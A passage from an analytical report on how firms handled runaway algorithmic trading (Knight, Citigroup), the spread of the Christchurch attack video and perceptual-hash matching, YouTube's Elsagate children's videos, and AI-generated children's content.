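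Citigroup has less excuse than Knight for being unprepared. For nine years, another of its offices had a working version of the control it lacked. The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, when an unmatched purchase of two million shares cost the bank $2.7 million. That year, its internal auditors reported that they could place only "limited assurance" on its controls for electronic trading.

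The PRA accepts that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and risk staff identified between 2018 and 2022, and that it kept the regulator informed. That record counts against saying that the firm tolerated the harm, though by 2022 it seems to have still lacked a basic safeguard despite an earlier incident. The two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

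### What the rules now require

The American market access rule, as the SEC applied it to Knight, requires limits that block orders automatically and procedures for staff to follow when a system fails. European law also explicitly requires a kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, governs firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain has kept its own version. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which Knight's staff needed to know about the 33 Account.

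The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, calls this function essential in *Kill functionality* (2017). But cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades. Knight's child orders were turning into trades at 1,480 a second, so cancelling the waiting ones would have achieved little unless the firm also stopped SMARS from sending more. Someone also has to decide to use a kill switch, and at both Knight and Citigroup that decision came late. Limits that act before an order leaves the firm avoid this delay.

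RTS 6 requires these as well. Firms must limit the price, size and value of orders, the number of messages they send, and how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how it expects firms to apply these limits, and several points closely match the two accidents. As well as checking each child order separately, firms should compare the running total with the parent order to prevent "possible loops of the executing algorithm", which is what went wrong at Knight.

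The law requires hard blocks, and a limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as one. ESMA also recommends that traders have to take an active step, such as retyping the order, to dismiss a softer warning. Citigroup's pop-up, which let a trader dismiss hundreds of warnings at once, would fall well short of this recommendation.

Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and it lists retraining machine-learning components among the changes after which firms should consider new tests. Knight's counter is an example from ordinary code, where a change made for one application disabled a safeguard in another. The briefing is not binding, as ESMA (2026) noted on publishing it, but the rules it interprets are.

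### What supervisors have found since

The briefing grew out of a review that ESMA and national regulators began in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. (Citigroup's mistaken orders had gone to exchanges in four Nordic countries and elsewhere.) Most firms had built automatic limits into their trading, but how they set up and managed these limits was "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

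British findings were somewhat better. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate limits on orders. Many tried out new algorithms with small pilot trades before using them fully. But some firms had no formal written procedure for deploying an algorithm, unclear responsibility for key parts of the process, or unsophisticated testing. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) disclosed that the regulator had required two firms to attest formally to their progress.

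Ten firms is a small sample, and the FCA relied largely on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents. But the pattern is hopeful if it holds more widely. Thirteen years after Knight, some firms could still repeat its original mistake of failing to update a server, but a limit on orders would now have a good chance of stopping the erroneous orders within seconds.

The Citigroup accident shows that runaway trading did not end with Knight. It is the latest case for which this report has regulators' detailed findings to compare with Knight's, but there may have been others since. The SEC took over 14 months to publish its findings on Knight, and the British regulators took two years to publish theirs on Citigroup, so a serious accident in 2025 might still have no public account.

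## Blocking copies of a known video: the Christchurch attack

Knight and Citigroup could limit their losses by stopping their own orders, but a platform has no equivalent way to get rid of a video, because its users keep posting new copies. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook Live. In one way, the platforms' task afterwards was easier than finding hate speech, because they knew which video they were looking for and didn't have to argue about what counted as harmful.

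### The first day

Most of what outsiders know about the stream comes from Facebook. Rosen, a vice-president of the company, reports in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the 17-minute broadcast drew fewer than 200 views while live. The first report of the video came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views in total. Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the web forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

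Over the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies as people tried to upload them, and removed about 300,000 more that had already gone up. It caught an average of about 17 copies a second, 80% of them before they were posted.

Like Facebook's figures for hate speech, the 80% leaves out any copies the company missed, so the true share was lower. Facebook also did not say how many views the 300,000 copies that got through received.

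Facebook's classifiers had not detected the original stream. Rosen said this was because classifiers need thousands of examples to learn from, and videos like this one are rare. Footage from shooting games also looks similar. If the software had flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might have missed real emergencies.

### How software recognises a copy

Once Facebook had the original video, it could look for copies without a classifier. The simplest method is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact data in a file. Identical files have identical codes, but saving a video in another format changes the code completely. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which are short codes that stay similar when someone alters the video slightly.

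Facebook released two of its methods to the public five months after the attack, as Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, announced. The one for still images, PDQ, works in four steps, which the documentation of the software library imghash sets out in more detail:

1. Shrink the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and discard the colour.
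2. Blur it slightly, so that fine detail does not matter.
3. Describe it as a mixture of wave patterns of light and dark, and keep the 256 numbers that give the strength of the broadest patterns.
4. Write a 1 for each number above the median of the 256, and a 0 for each of the others.

The software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their fingerprints differ. The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures differ at about 128 of the 256 positions, as two series of coin tosses would. According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), PDQ's developers treat a difference of 30 or less as a confident match.

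An invented example with eight numbers instead of 256 shows the idea. Suppose that two fingerprints match if they differ in no more than two places:

| Picture | Strength of eight patterns | Median | Fingerprint | Differences from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 9, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3, 6, 4 | 5 | 10101010 | 0 |
| Same frame, saved at lower quality | 9, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3, 5, 6 | 5.5 | 10101001 | 2 (match) |
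| Same frame, filmed off a television | 3, 8, 6, 2, 1, 9, 7, 4 | 5 | 01100110 | 4 (no match) |

A person would recognise all three pictures as the same scene, but the third picture's fingerprint differs from the original's as much as a random fingerprint would.

The video method, TMK+PDQF, samples 15 frames a second, computes a set of numbers like PDQ's for each frame, and averages them over time in a way that also reflects their order. It then compares two videos, first using a small summary of each and then a much larger one. The videos match only if both comparisons score at least 0.7.

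Dalins and his colleagues, who worked with the Australian Federal Police, tested both methods on 225,887 images and 3,366 videos from real criminal investigations. PDQ matched 99.96% of the images after a change of format. The video method matched every video after a change of format, size or compression. Both did much worse when the team removed or covered part of the picture. On a laptop, fingerprinting a video took about a fortieth of its running time, which would be about 25 seconds for the Christchurch broadcast.

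### Why copies got through

Facebook fingerprinted the original video and set its systems to remove anything visually similar, according to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand*. But many people were sharing versions that the software would not recognise as similar. A phone recording of a television also captures the frame of the set, reflections on the glass, and perhaps a news banner. A recording of a computer screen may include the browser's toolbar. If a website cuts the video to an excerpt, individual frames may still match the original, but an average over the whole video may not. Meta has since published a simpler method, vPDQ, that counts how many similar frames two videos share, which should suit excerpts better.

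Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. It could fingerprint each version and block further copies, but only after someone had found that version.

Rosen attributes the versions to two groups. A core group kept uploading copies edited to get past the filters. A much larger group unintentionally made matching harder by filming a screen and sending the recording to a friend. Some of these people admired the killer, some were curious, and others wanted to condemn him. Television channels and news sites had also shown parts of the video, which gave people more versions to record and probably led some of them to look for the original.

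The difference matters when judging Facebook's effort because determined evaders adapt to each new filter, while ordinary sharers don't. An owner can never be sure of having beaten the evaders, but it could test its filters in advance against the recordings people make by filming their televisions after any dramatic broadcast. To explain why the filters were not ready, Rosen says they had worked well on official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, which mainstream media did not rebroadcast and few ordinary people passed on. He doesn't say how many of the 300,000 copies came from evaders and how many from ordinary sharers.

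On the day of the attack, Facebook began matching soundtracks as well as pictures, using an experimental system it had already been building. This let it find videos whose pictures had changed too much to match, such as a phone recording of a television, which still captures the sound. Audio matching could not find copies that had lost their original sound, and Facebook did not publish how many copies it caught.

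### YouTube turns off its own features

Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said in an interview on radio station KETR (2019) that users were uploading about one copy of the video a second at some points in the first few hours. YouTube fingerprinted the original immediately, but its software could not recognise very short or heavily altered clips. A Washington Post report, republished as The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, describes what Mohan did next.

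Normally, YouTube's software flagged a video and a person decided whether to remove it. On the night of the attack, Mohan and other executives dropped the human review and let the software delete whatever it judged to show the most violent parts. By the middle of the next day Mohan was still dissatisfied, so he also turned off the tool that let users search for recent uploads. Unlike a filter, hiding new uploads keeps people from finding a copy that the software has not recognised.

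Both measures were limited, and both affected more than copies of the attack video. Without human review, YouTube deleted many harmless videos, and their publishers had to appeal. Without the search tool, nobody could look for the latest uploads on any subject. About 24 hours after the attack, officials felt that the problem was increasingly under control. YouTube declined to say how many copies it had removed, so outsiders can't judge how much either measure helped.

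Neither measure required new technology, which suggests that YouTube could have done more in the first hours. Mohan said, "Frankly, I would have liked to get a handle on this earlier." YouTube was better organised than Knight had been, with executives on call for such crises. But it seems to have had no rule for when to suspend human review or search, so Mohan had to decide during the crisis.

### News and evidence

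YouTube's wrongful deletions illustrate a broader objection to automatic matching. A fingerprint records only what a picture looks like, so it can't distinguish a clip in a news report from the same clip in a post praising the killer. Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too* cites the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human rights abuses, which reported that YouTube's automated tools had removed over 100,000 of its videos.

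Facebook banned every copy of the Christchurch video, including short excerpts in news reports and posts meant to raise awareness. Reviewers therefore did not have to judge why someone had posted the video, and matching could enforce the rule as written. But the ban also applied to people with good reasons to show the footage. In The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019), Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford, said that a company can either rely on human judgement or decide that removing something matters so much that it will accept losing lawful and important speech as well.

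A total ban is easier to defend for one video of a massacre than for all terrorist content, a category that companies define differently. Just Security accepts that suspending human review may have been right after Christchurch, but opposes making it normal practice.

### Were the companies unable to do better?

No platform could have blocked every copy. A new version can't be fingerprinted until someone finds it, and a threshold loose enough to match versions nobody has found yet also matches unrelated material. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) reported a false-match rate of 1% when PDQ fingerprints could differ at up to 32.5% of positions, or about 83 of the 256. At that rate, the 350 million photos a day that Masnick cited for Facebook would produce 3.5 million false matches daily. Researchers have mostly used much stricter thresholds,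 such as 32 or 40 positions, and *PIXELMOD* (2024) notes that the right threshold depends on the material.

Facebook may not have had to let 300,000 copies through. It had about 15,000 content reviewers, so each would have had to remove only 20 copies. The hard part must have been finding the copies, which better matching would have made easier. Facebook had already started building audio matching but had not finished it.

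Facebook's handling of user reports was another weakness, separate from matching. Facebook prioritized reports about videos that were still live, but prioritized those about recently ended videos only if the report mentioned suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video gave a different reason, so the report went through other procedures. Extending the priority to other kinds of violence would have required a policy change and perhaps more reviewers. It might have prevented some views of the original, although the copy on the file-sharing site may already have been beyond reach.

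In the companies' defence, they had not faced so many copies before. Videos of the mass shootings in Las Vegas in 2017 and Pittsburgh in 2018 had spread, but none was live footage from the killer. Mohan said that copies of the Christchurch video arrived faster and in far greater numbers. But Rosen acknowledges that violent videos, including live ones, had gone viral before. Facebook seems to have been unable to remove every copy, and unprepared for many of the copies it missed.

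*A Year Later, Christchurch Attack Videos Still on Facebook*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates technology companies, identified eight clips that had apparently been up since shortly after the attack. The group attributed this to Facebook's "inability, or unwillingness". Eight is a tiny number compared with the 4.5 million items related to the attack that Facebook said it had removed, but it includes only the clips that one group found. Several were recordings of another screen or had altered pictures or sound, which fits the explanation that matching had failed.

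Facebook had put a warning about violent or graphic content on two of the eight clips, but let users click through. Some part of its system had apparently recognised these clips as violent, but nobody had identified them as the video the company had banned outright. These two are harder to excuse than the other six because the failure looks more like poor coordination than a limit of the technology.

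Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who became a critic of the company, told the Washington Post that YouTube had no real incentive to make big changes unless users left. His complaint is about the months between crises, when a company decides what to build, so Mohan's efforts that night do not answer it. It is also hard to test from outside. Nothing either company did that day suggests it was content to leave copies up, but both had products that made such a crisis more likely, and Facebook chose to keep live video open.

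### Delaying or limiting live video

Television stations often broadcast live events a few seconds late so that a producer can cut away. After the attack, some people asked Facebook to do the same. Rosen refused, saying that a delay would not solve the problem because Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, and that it would slow the user reports that help Facebook send emergency services to someone in danger.

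The first reason holds if nobody is watching during the delay. A television delay works because the station employs a producer to watch, and Facebook could not employ one for each of millions of broadcasts. A delay would not have given viewers more time to report the Christchurch stream either, because they would have seen it later too. Facebook's software might have used the extra time, but it did not recognise the attack. If Facebook's account of its systems in 2019 is accurate, a short delay would have achieved almost nothing that day.

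A better classifier would make a delay more useful, because software could stop a violent stream before anyone saw it. Rosen's second reason would still apply, since delaying every broadcast would slow the response to a suicide attempt, where minutes may matter. A company could delay only the streams its software flags as suspicious, but it would then depend on the software to flag the right ones.

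Facebook could also have limited who could broadcast. About two months after the attack, it introduced a "one strike" rule that barred anyone who broke its most serious rules from Facebook Live for a set period, such as 30 days. It could have done this before the attack, since suspending an account from a feature is technically simple. But the rule affects only people Facebook has already caught. A stricter rule, such as letting only long-established accounts broadcast to the public, would stop more attackers, but it would also prevent a bystander with a new account from broadcasting police violence live.

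Facebook could also have closed Facebook Live altogether, but that would have ended millions of legitimate broadcasts a day, and an attacker could have turned to a competitor. The case for closing it is stronger if live video encourages attacks as well as showing them. *Live streaming motivated the Buffalo shooter* (Axios, 2022) reports that the man arrested for a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, that year said being able to broadcast it was part of his motivation. His statement doesn't show how many attacks a limit would prevent, particularly when other services offer live video too. But it does point to a possible harm that counting views leaves out.

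### Faster removal, and 3 million views

In October 2019, a gunman who had failed to get into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, killed two people nearby and streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's streaming site. The Buffalo gunman, who killed ten people in May 2022, used Twitch too. The platforms' own figures, together with a count of the Buffalo audience from screenshots in Kotaku, show how the first response changed:

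| Attack | Live audience | When the platform removed the original |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Under 200 views | More than 29 minutes after the stream began |
| Halle, October 2019 | About 5 viewers | About 30 minutes after the stream ended |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | About 20 viewers | Under 2 minutes after the violence began |

Hadero (2022) compared the two minutes Twitch took to stop a livestream with 17 minutes for Facebook at Christchurch. This understates the improvement, because 17 minutes is the length of the Christchurch broadcast, and the video was still up when the first report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

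Within two minutes, Twitch had done nearly everything an owner could do about the original Buffalo video, but somebody saved a copy. *Why suppressing violent videos is a constant problem for tech companies* (Allyn, 2022) reported that the copy drew more than 3 million views on the video site Streamable before the site took it down. Links to the footage remained available on Facebook for hours. The size of the eventual audience depended on these other companies, which knew what to look for, as Facebook had in 2019, and had had three more years to prepare.

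Public accounts of more recent attacks seldom include times and view counts that can be compared with these. When a student in Nashville streamed a school shooting on the site Kick in January 2025, Kick said that it had swiftly banned the account. On 21 October 2026, a 16-year-old in Kuching, Malaysia, attacked a teacher with an axe at about 7:50 in the morning, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian teen arrested after livestreaming alleged axe attack on teacher* (2026). Reporters asked the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, why Facebook had not detected or stopped the stream. He replied that platforms had failed to prevent such broadcasts in several other countries and that Malaysia's regulator was investigating (Morden, *MCMC probes livestream of alleged teacher attack in Sarawak*, 2026).

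### Shared databases

Platforms coordinate their response to these attacks through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a shared database of fingerprints. When one member finds a new version of a video, the others can use its fingerprint to look for copies without exchanging the video. After Christchurch, Facebook shared fingerprints of more than 800 versions. At least 13 companies were using the database at the time, and GIFCT now has 44 members (GIFCT, 2026).

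When a perpetrator's own footage of an attack is spreading, GIFCT's protocol is to alert all members, collect information about the attack, and inform the government of the country concerned. After Kuching, members added about 826 visually distinct items in 31 hours, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). Facebook found a similar number of versions after Christchurch, although the 826 items include still images and come from many companies.

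Few incidents produce so many items. According to GIFCT, members added about 42 after an attack in Rome a month earlier, about four after the incident in Umhlali, South Africa, and about three after the one in Banga, in the Philippines. A company could therefore handle several attacks well and still be unprepared for the next one. The counts don't measure how many copies members blocked or how many people saw the rest.

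GIFCT activated the protocol for Kuching about 13 hours after the attack. It says it was already in touch with members by then, and members can share fingerprints outside an activation, so some of the work may have begun much earlier. But Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours, so a 13-hour delay could matter a great deal.

The database also can't find footage that shares no frames with the original. In October 2026, TikTok removed 37 videos linked to white supremacist attacks after further complaints from campaigners, according to GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026). Some used a video game to re-create mass shootings. Finding those takes a classifier or a person, and telling them apart from ordinary game footage is again a problem.

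Members are not obliged to remove anything in particular, and each checks content against its own terms of service. In 2019, Just Security complained that outsiders could not see what was in the database, how often it was wrong, or what companies did with a match. If one member adds a news clip by mistake, others that delete matches automatically may repeat the error without anyone reviewing the clip.

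### What the law requires

In April 2019, weeks after the Christchurch attack, Australia made it a crime for internet and hosting companies to fail to report or remove certain extremely violent material connected with Australia, if the perpetrator or an accomplice had produced it. Dalins and his colleagues tested Facebook's fingerprints partly because they expected the police to receive many reports about near-identical files.

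The European Union's rules on terrorist content, adopted in 2021 as Regulation 2021/784, require a platform to remove an item within an hour of receiving an order from a national authority. They exempt material shared for journalism, education or research, and do not oblige companies to use automated tools. Facebook dealt with an average of 62,500 copies of the Christchurch video an hour on the first day, and no authority could have issued an order for each of them. How well copies are blocked in a crisis of that size still depends mainly on the matching systems that companies have chosen to build.

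Malaysia's government also wants platforms to take responsibility for the original broadcast. A week after the Kuching attack, Fahmi said platforms must ensure that live streams comply with the law, according to The Star's *Digital platforms must ensure live streams comply with the law, says Fahmi* (2026). Fingerprinting cannot do this because a new attack has no earlier copy to match. A platform would have to recognise the violence as it happened, or restrict who can broadcast.

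## Disturbing children's videos on YouTube

In 2017, YouTube had to find thousands of different disturbing videos, whereas platforms had only one to look for after the Christchurch attack. The YouTube videos showed characters such as Peppa Pig, Spider-Man, or Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* in violent or sexual scenes, and many were made to look like ordinary cartoons for small children. The scandal became known as Elsagate. Fingerprinting was little help because it finds only copies of a video that somebody has already identified.

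### How the videos reached children

*Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (Bridle, 2017) described how uploaders copied characters and songs that were already popular with children, and filled their titles with common search terms such as "Learn Colors" and "Nursery Rhymes". Some channels seemed to assemble videos automatically from stock animations and soundtracks. YouTube had at least 17 million versions of the song "Finger Family".

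YouTube's software used titles and tags to help decide which searches a video matched and which other videos it resembled. It therefore treated a violent cartoon with Peppa Pig's name in its title and tags much like a real episode, and could line it up to play next. YouTube then started the video automatically, so a small child didn't have to choose it. The uploaders and YouTube's owner, Google, both earned money from the advertisements, as the Boston broadcaster GBH (2017) explained. Unlike Knight, which lost money while its fault lasted, YouTube earned a little from these videos for as long as they carried advertisements.

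Many of the videos were just odd. Bridle describes one that swaps the heads of characters from Disney's *Aladdin* while a girl from another film cries or cheers, and calls it "off" but not inappropriate. Others were much worse. In one, which came up on the first page of a search for "peppa pig dentist", the dentist more or less tortures Peppa. Some of the violent videos were parodies that adults had made for other adults, but they looked enough like the originals for children to watch them. Bridle also warned that bots had inflated the view counts, so nobody outside YouTube could tell how many children had seen the videos.

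### The removals of 2017

YouTube launched the YouTube Kids app in 2015 as a safer place for young children, and by 2017 about 11 million people used it every week. In early November 2017, the *New York Times* reported that a mother had found her three-year-old watching a fake *PAW Patrol* cartoon about suicide. Malik Ducard, YouTube's head of family content, called such videos "the extreme needle in the haystack" and said they made up less than 0.005% of the app's videos over the previous 30 days, according to IBTimes UK's *Youtube Kids app shows three-year-old boy fake PAW Patrol cartoon suicide video*.

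That is fewer than one video in 20,000. If the disturbing videos made up the same share of views, and each user watched 20 videos a week, children could still have come across them up to 11,000 times a week.

The company acted quickly once the story was out. On 22 November, Wright (2017) announced in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had closed over 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. It also put an age limit on videos that used family characters for adult humour. Two weeks later, Ducard (2017) wrote in *Dear YouTube family creator community* that the company had removed hundreds of accounts and over 150,000 videos in "the past week alone". These were probably not a further 150,000, because Tubefilter had already reported the figure on 23 November in *YouTube Details Its Efforts To Remove More Than 150,000 Inappropriate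 Children's Videos* (2017).

YouTube had known about the problem since at least June, when it told uploaders that it would remove advertisements from any video showing family characters behaving violently or offensively. By late November, it had removed them from about 3.5 million videos. This made the videos less profitable but did not by itself stop children from watching them.

Wright gave a fair reason for not deleting all of them. Many mainstream cartoons are meant for adults, and a person dressed as a children's character may be at a comic convention. Ducard also apologised to makers of legitimate family videos who were mistakenly affected by the removals. But YouTube removed 150,000 videos within weeks of a newspaper story, so it could probably have removed many of them before the story ran.

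### A study of what remained

Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, investigated how many disturbing children's videos were still on the main YouTube site and whether software could find them. They searched for ordinary cartoons and for terms from the titles of videos that people had complained about on the Reddit forum ElsaGate. They added some random and popular videos, then followed YouTube's recommendations from each video, which gave them over 800,000 videos.

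Two of the researchers and one of 76 students reviewed each video in a smaller sample. They labelled a video "disturbing" if it was aimed at children under six but contained, for example, sexual hints, child abuse or frightening scenes. The category was broad enough that even injections and insect attacks could count. The labellers' agreement was 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped the 4% of videos on which all three labellers disagreed, leaving 4,797, of which 929 were labelled disturbing.

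The researchers trained a classifier on the videos' titles, tags, thumbnails and viewing statistics, but not on the footage. It classified only 64% of videos correctly using the four original labels. When the researchers merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3%, but a program that approved every video would have scored 71.9%, because that share of the sample was appropriate.

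Accuracy on a sample like this also says little about how a filter would perform on a site where harmful videos are much rarer. The classifier judged 1.1% of the 233,337 videos from the Elsagate searches to be inappropriate. Suppose that 1.1% is the true prevalence, and that the classifier is right 84.3% of the time about both kinds of video. It then catches 84.3% of the inappropriate ones and wrongly flags 15.7% of the rest. The precision formula from earlier gives:

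(0.843 × 0.011) ÷ (0.843 × 0.011 + 0.157 × 0.989) ≈ 0.056

Only about 6% of the flagged videos would be inappropriate, so reviewers would have to go through some 38,000 videos to find about 2,200 inappropriate ones. At a minute per video, 80 reviewers could do that in one eight-hour day.

The real classifier erred mainly by missing disturbing videos rather than by raising false alarms. It flagged only 2,447 of the 233,337 videos, so its false alarm rate must have been far below 15.7%. In a later test, the researchers checked 338 of its flags by hand and found that 84.6% of the videos were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed and found that 1.6% were disturbing. If that sample was typical, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos and found 286. The estimate is rough, since 1.6% of 300 is only about five videos, but it suggests that the classifier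 behaved like one with a high threshold, in that most of its flags were correct but it missed most of the disturbing videos.

That test simulated a toddler who searches for a cartoon, picks one of the top ten results at random, and then clicks on recommendations ten times. When the search used Elsagate terms with the offensive words removed, 3.5% of sessions included at least one video the classifier flagged, compared with 1.3% for ordinary cartoon searches. Given how much the classifier missed, the true figures were probably higher.

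The researchers conclude that children are "likely" to come across disturbing videos. That is a strong word for a 3.5% chance per session, but it is more reasonable for a child who watches every day. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such video in 30 sessions is about 66%. But real children don't click at random. The researchers also couldn't test YouTube Kids, because YouTube gave outsiders no automated way to collect its videos.

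By May 2019, 20.5% of the videos labelled disturbing were no longer on YouTube. Uploaders may have deleted some of them, since 9.65% of the suitable videos were gone too. YouTube had age-restricted only 6.9% of the disturbing videos that remained. The disturbing videos were on average 942 days old, dating from about October 2016, so many of those that remained had probably been online throughout the removals of 2017.

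This looks bad for YouTube, because the researchers found most of these videos with search terms from a public forum. But some of the remaining videos may have been cartoons showing a scary injection, which a YouTube reviewer could have watched and decided to allow. The 20.5% figure may therefore partly reflect YouTube's rules, not just its failure to find disturbing videos.

### Checking every video for young children

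YouTube could also have kept unchecked videos out of its children's app. In April 2018, it began offering parents collections of channels chosen by its own team or by partners such as Sesame Workshop. Parents who turned off search would get only channels that the YouTube Kids team had verified. But parents had to choose these settings, and the company kept the more open version of the app, saying that "no system is perfect".

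In 2019, YouTube considered going further by having people check every video in YouTube Kids aimed at children under eight. According to *Susan Wojcicki is pushing to make YouTube responsible. PewDiePie is not pleased* (2019), a Bloomberg report republished by the Los Angeles Times, this was one of the proposals from a team of more than 40 employees, code-named Crosswalk, that was preparing for a ruling by the American consumer regulator. Staff had drafted a press release, but Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, and her deputies dropped the plan at the last minute.

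One person involved recalled that YouTube rejected the plan because choosing videos by hand would make it look too much like a media company and not enough like a neutral platform. A spokeswoman denied that YouTube had rejected the idea because it would put the company in charge of programming, but would not give the actual reason. These accounts come from anonymous sources, so they are weak evidence about motive. They are better evidence that YouTube thought the plan was practical, because companies don't usually draft a press release for something they believe they can't do.

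The usual argument against human review is that people upload too much video to watch. People were uploading more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Watching all of it at normal speed would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. YouTube's software also couldn't reliably identify what was in a video before people started watching it.

A children's app does not need all those videos. If YouTube had employed 1,000 reviewers on the same shifts, they could have watched about 2.9 million hours of video in a year, while a child who watches two hours a day sees 730 hours. The company could have limited the app to what its reviewers could check and added videos as they checked more.

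A checked library has drawbacks for users as well as for YouTube. Large studios would probably get through review first, and a small channel in a less common language might wait a long time. Reviewers would also disagree about borderline cases, as Papadamou's labellers did. Wojcicki made a similar argument about the whole site, telling CBS News that if YouTube were liable for everything it recommended, it would have to review it all and people would find far less information. Her argument is strong for the main site but much weaker for an app for under-eights, whose parents presumably expect somebody to have checked the videos.

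### Comments and recommendations

YouTube was willing to take a blunt measure against a different danger to children, adults leaving sexual comments under ordinary videos of them, such as clips that families had posted innocently. In November 2017, it began turning off comments, but only on videos where it saw such behaviour. Reports drew attention to the problem in early 2019, and on 28 February YouTube announced that it would turn off comments on videos showing minors more generally (Newcomb, 2019, *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments*).

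By June, YouTube had disabled comments on tens of millions of videos, according to its *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019). Creators complained of losing a valuable way to reach their audience, and the company acknowledged the loss but went ahead.

YouTube was less willing to give up recommendations. That month, the *New York Times* reported that YouTube's recommender was exposing innocent videos of children to people who might exploit them. Researchers said the fix was to stop recommending videos of children, which YouTube could already identify automatically. According to the newspaper's account, as reported in Streaming Media's *YouTube Highlights Video Policies Meant to Protect Minors*, YouTube refused because recommendations were its biggest source of traffic and removing them would hurt creators who relied on that traffic. Tubefilter (2019) reports that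 70% of views came from recommendations.

YouTube instead limited recommendations of videos that showed minors in risky situations, and said it had already done so for tens of millions of videos. When Tubefilter asked what the limits involved, the company declined to comment further, so it is unclear how much the change reduced the danger.

YouTube had the software to identify the videos and could have stopped recommending them, but it objected to the losses this would cause. Much of the loss would have fallen on families and small channels, as YouTube said, but some would have fallen on YouTube, which sells advertisements against those views. We can't infer much from this decision about violent cartoons, many of which show no real children. But it suggests how much the company was prepared to lose, since switching off comments probably reduced views far less than switching off recommendations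 would have.

Regulators forced a change that YouTube had not made by itself. In September 2019, Google paid $170 million to settle charges that it had illegally tracked children for advertising. From January 2020, uploaders had to say whether each video was made for children, and YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on those that were. Google expected creators who mostly made videos for children to lose most of their revenue.

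Google had told the regulator that it worried about laws that would force it to "identify and police" videos aimed at children. Yet YouTube announced that it would use machine learning to find videos that clearly targeted children, for example through characters, toys or games. Such software makes mistakes, but YouTube evidently thought it worked well enough to use.

### What YouTube could not do, and what it chose

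With the software of 2017, YouTube could not have found every disturbing cartoon on its main site. Too many videos arrived, the bad ones resembled the good ones, and even people who watched them disagreed about which were which. An honest owner would still probably have missed fewer than YouTube did, since the company had recognised the problem by June but removed most of the 150,000 videos only after the press reports. Until that November, YouTube seems to have failed largely because it was unprepared.

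YouTube Kids is harder to excuse because, from April 2018, the company had a version of the app that showed only channels its staff had verified, but didn't make it the default for young children. The company knew that some disturbing videos got through the open version's filters, and it had a way to keep nearly all of them out. On the evidence available, the remaining harm fits the definition of a tolerated harm. It may have been small, though, and parents who knew about the stricter setting could turn it on.

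Bridle's *The Great Distractor* later accused companies more generally of saying that nothing can be done because protecting children properly would mean a smaller business. This may be right about Crosswalk, but it does not fit everything YouTube did. The company gave up advertising on millions of videos, and by the end of 2019 it reported that views of videos that broke its rules had fallen by 80% in 18 months.

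### AI-generated videos for children

Generative AI has since made the copying much easier. One YouTube account that makes road-safety cartoons for children has posted more than 4,000 videos since April 2025, about ten a day, according to *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), a Chinese summary of Spanish and Canadian press reports. In one video, two children cross a road, and one turns into a balloon and floats away.

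In February 2026, the *New York Times* published an investigation of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to young children. The Star republished it as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*. In one 15-minute session that began with a video from the popular channel CoComelon, more than 40% of the videos that followed appeared to contain AI-generated pictures. Many of the channels claimed to be educational. One clip showed a horse with two arms and four legs hatching from an egg.

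Most of these videos are milder than the worst of Elsagate, which showed torture. A video of a horse hatching from an egg, for example, teaches children false biology but isn't violent. Child-development specialists worry that such videos overload small children's attention and confuse them about how the world works. They may be right, but the *Times* found few studies of how even ordinary short videos affect young children, so the size of the harm is uncertain. This matters for judging YouTube, because a company has less reason to accept a sweeping restriction to prevent a harm that nobody has measured.

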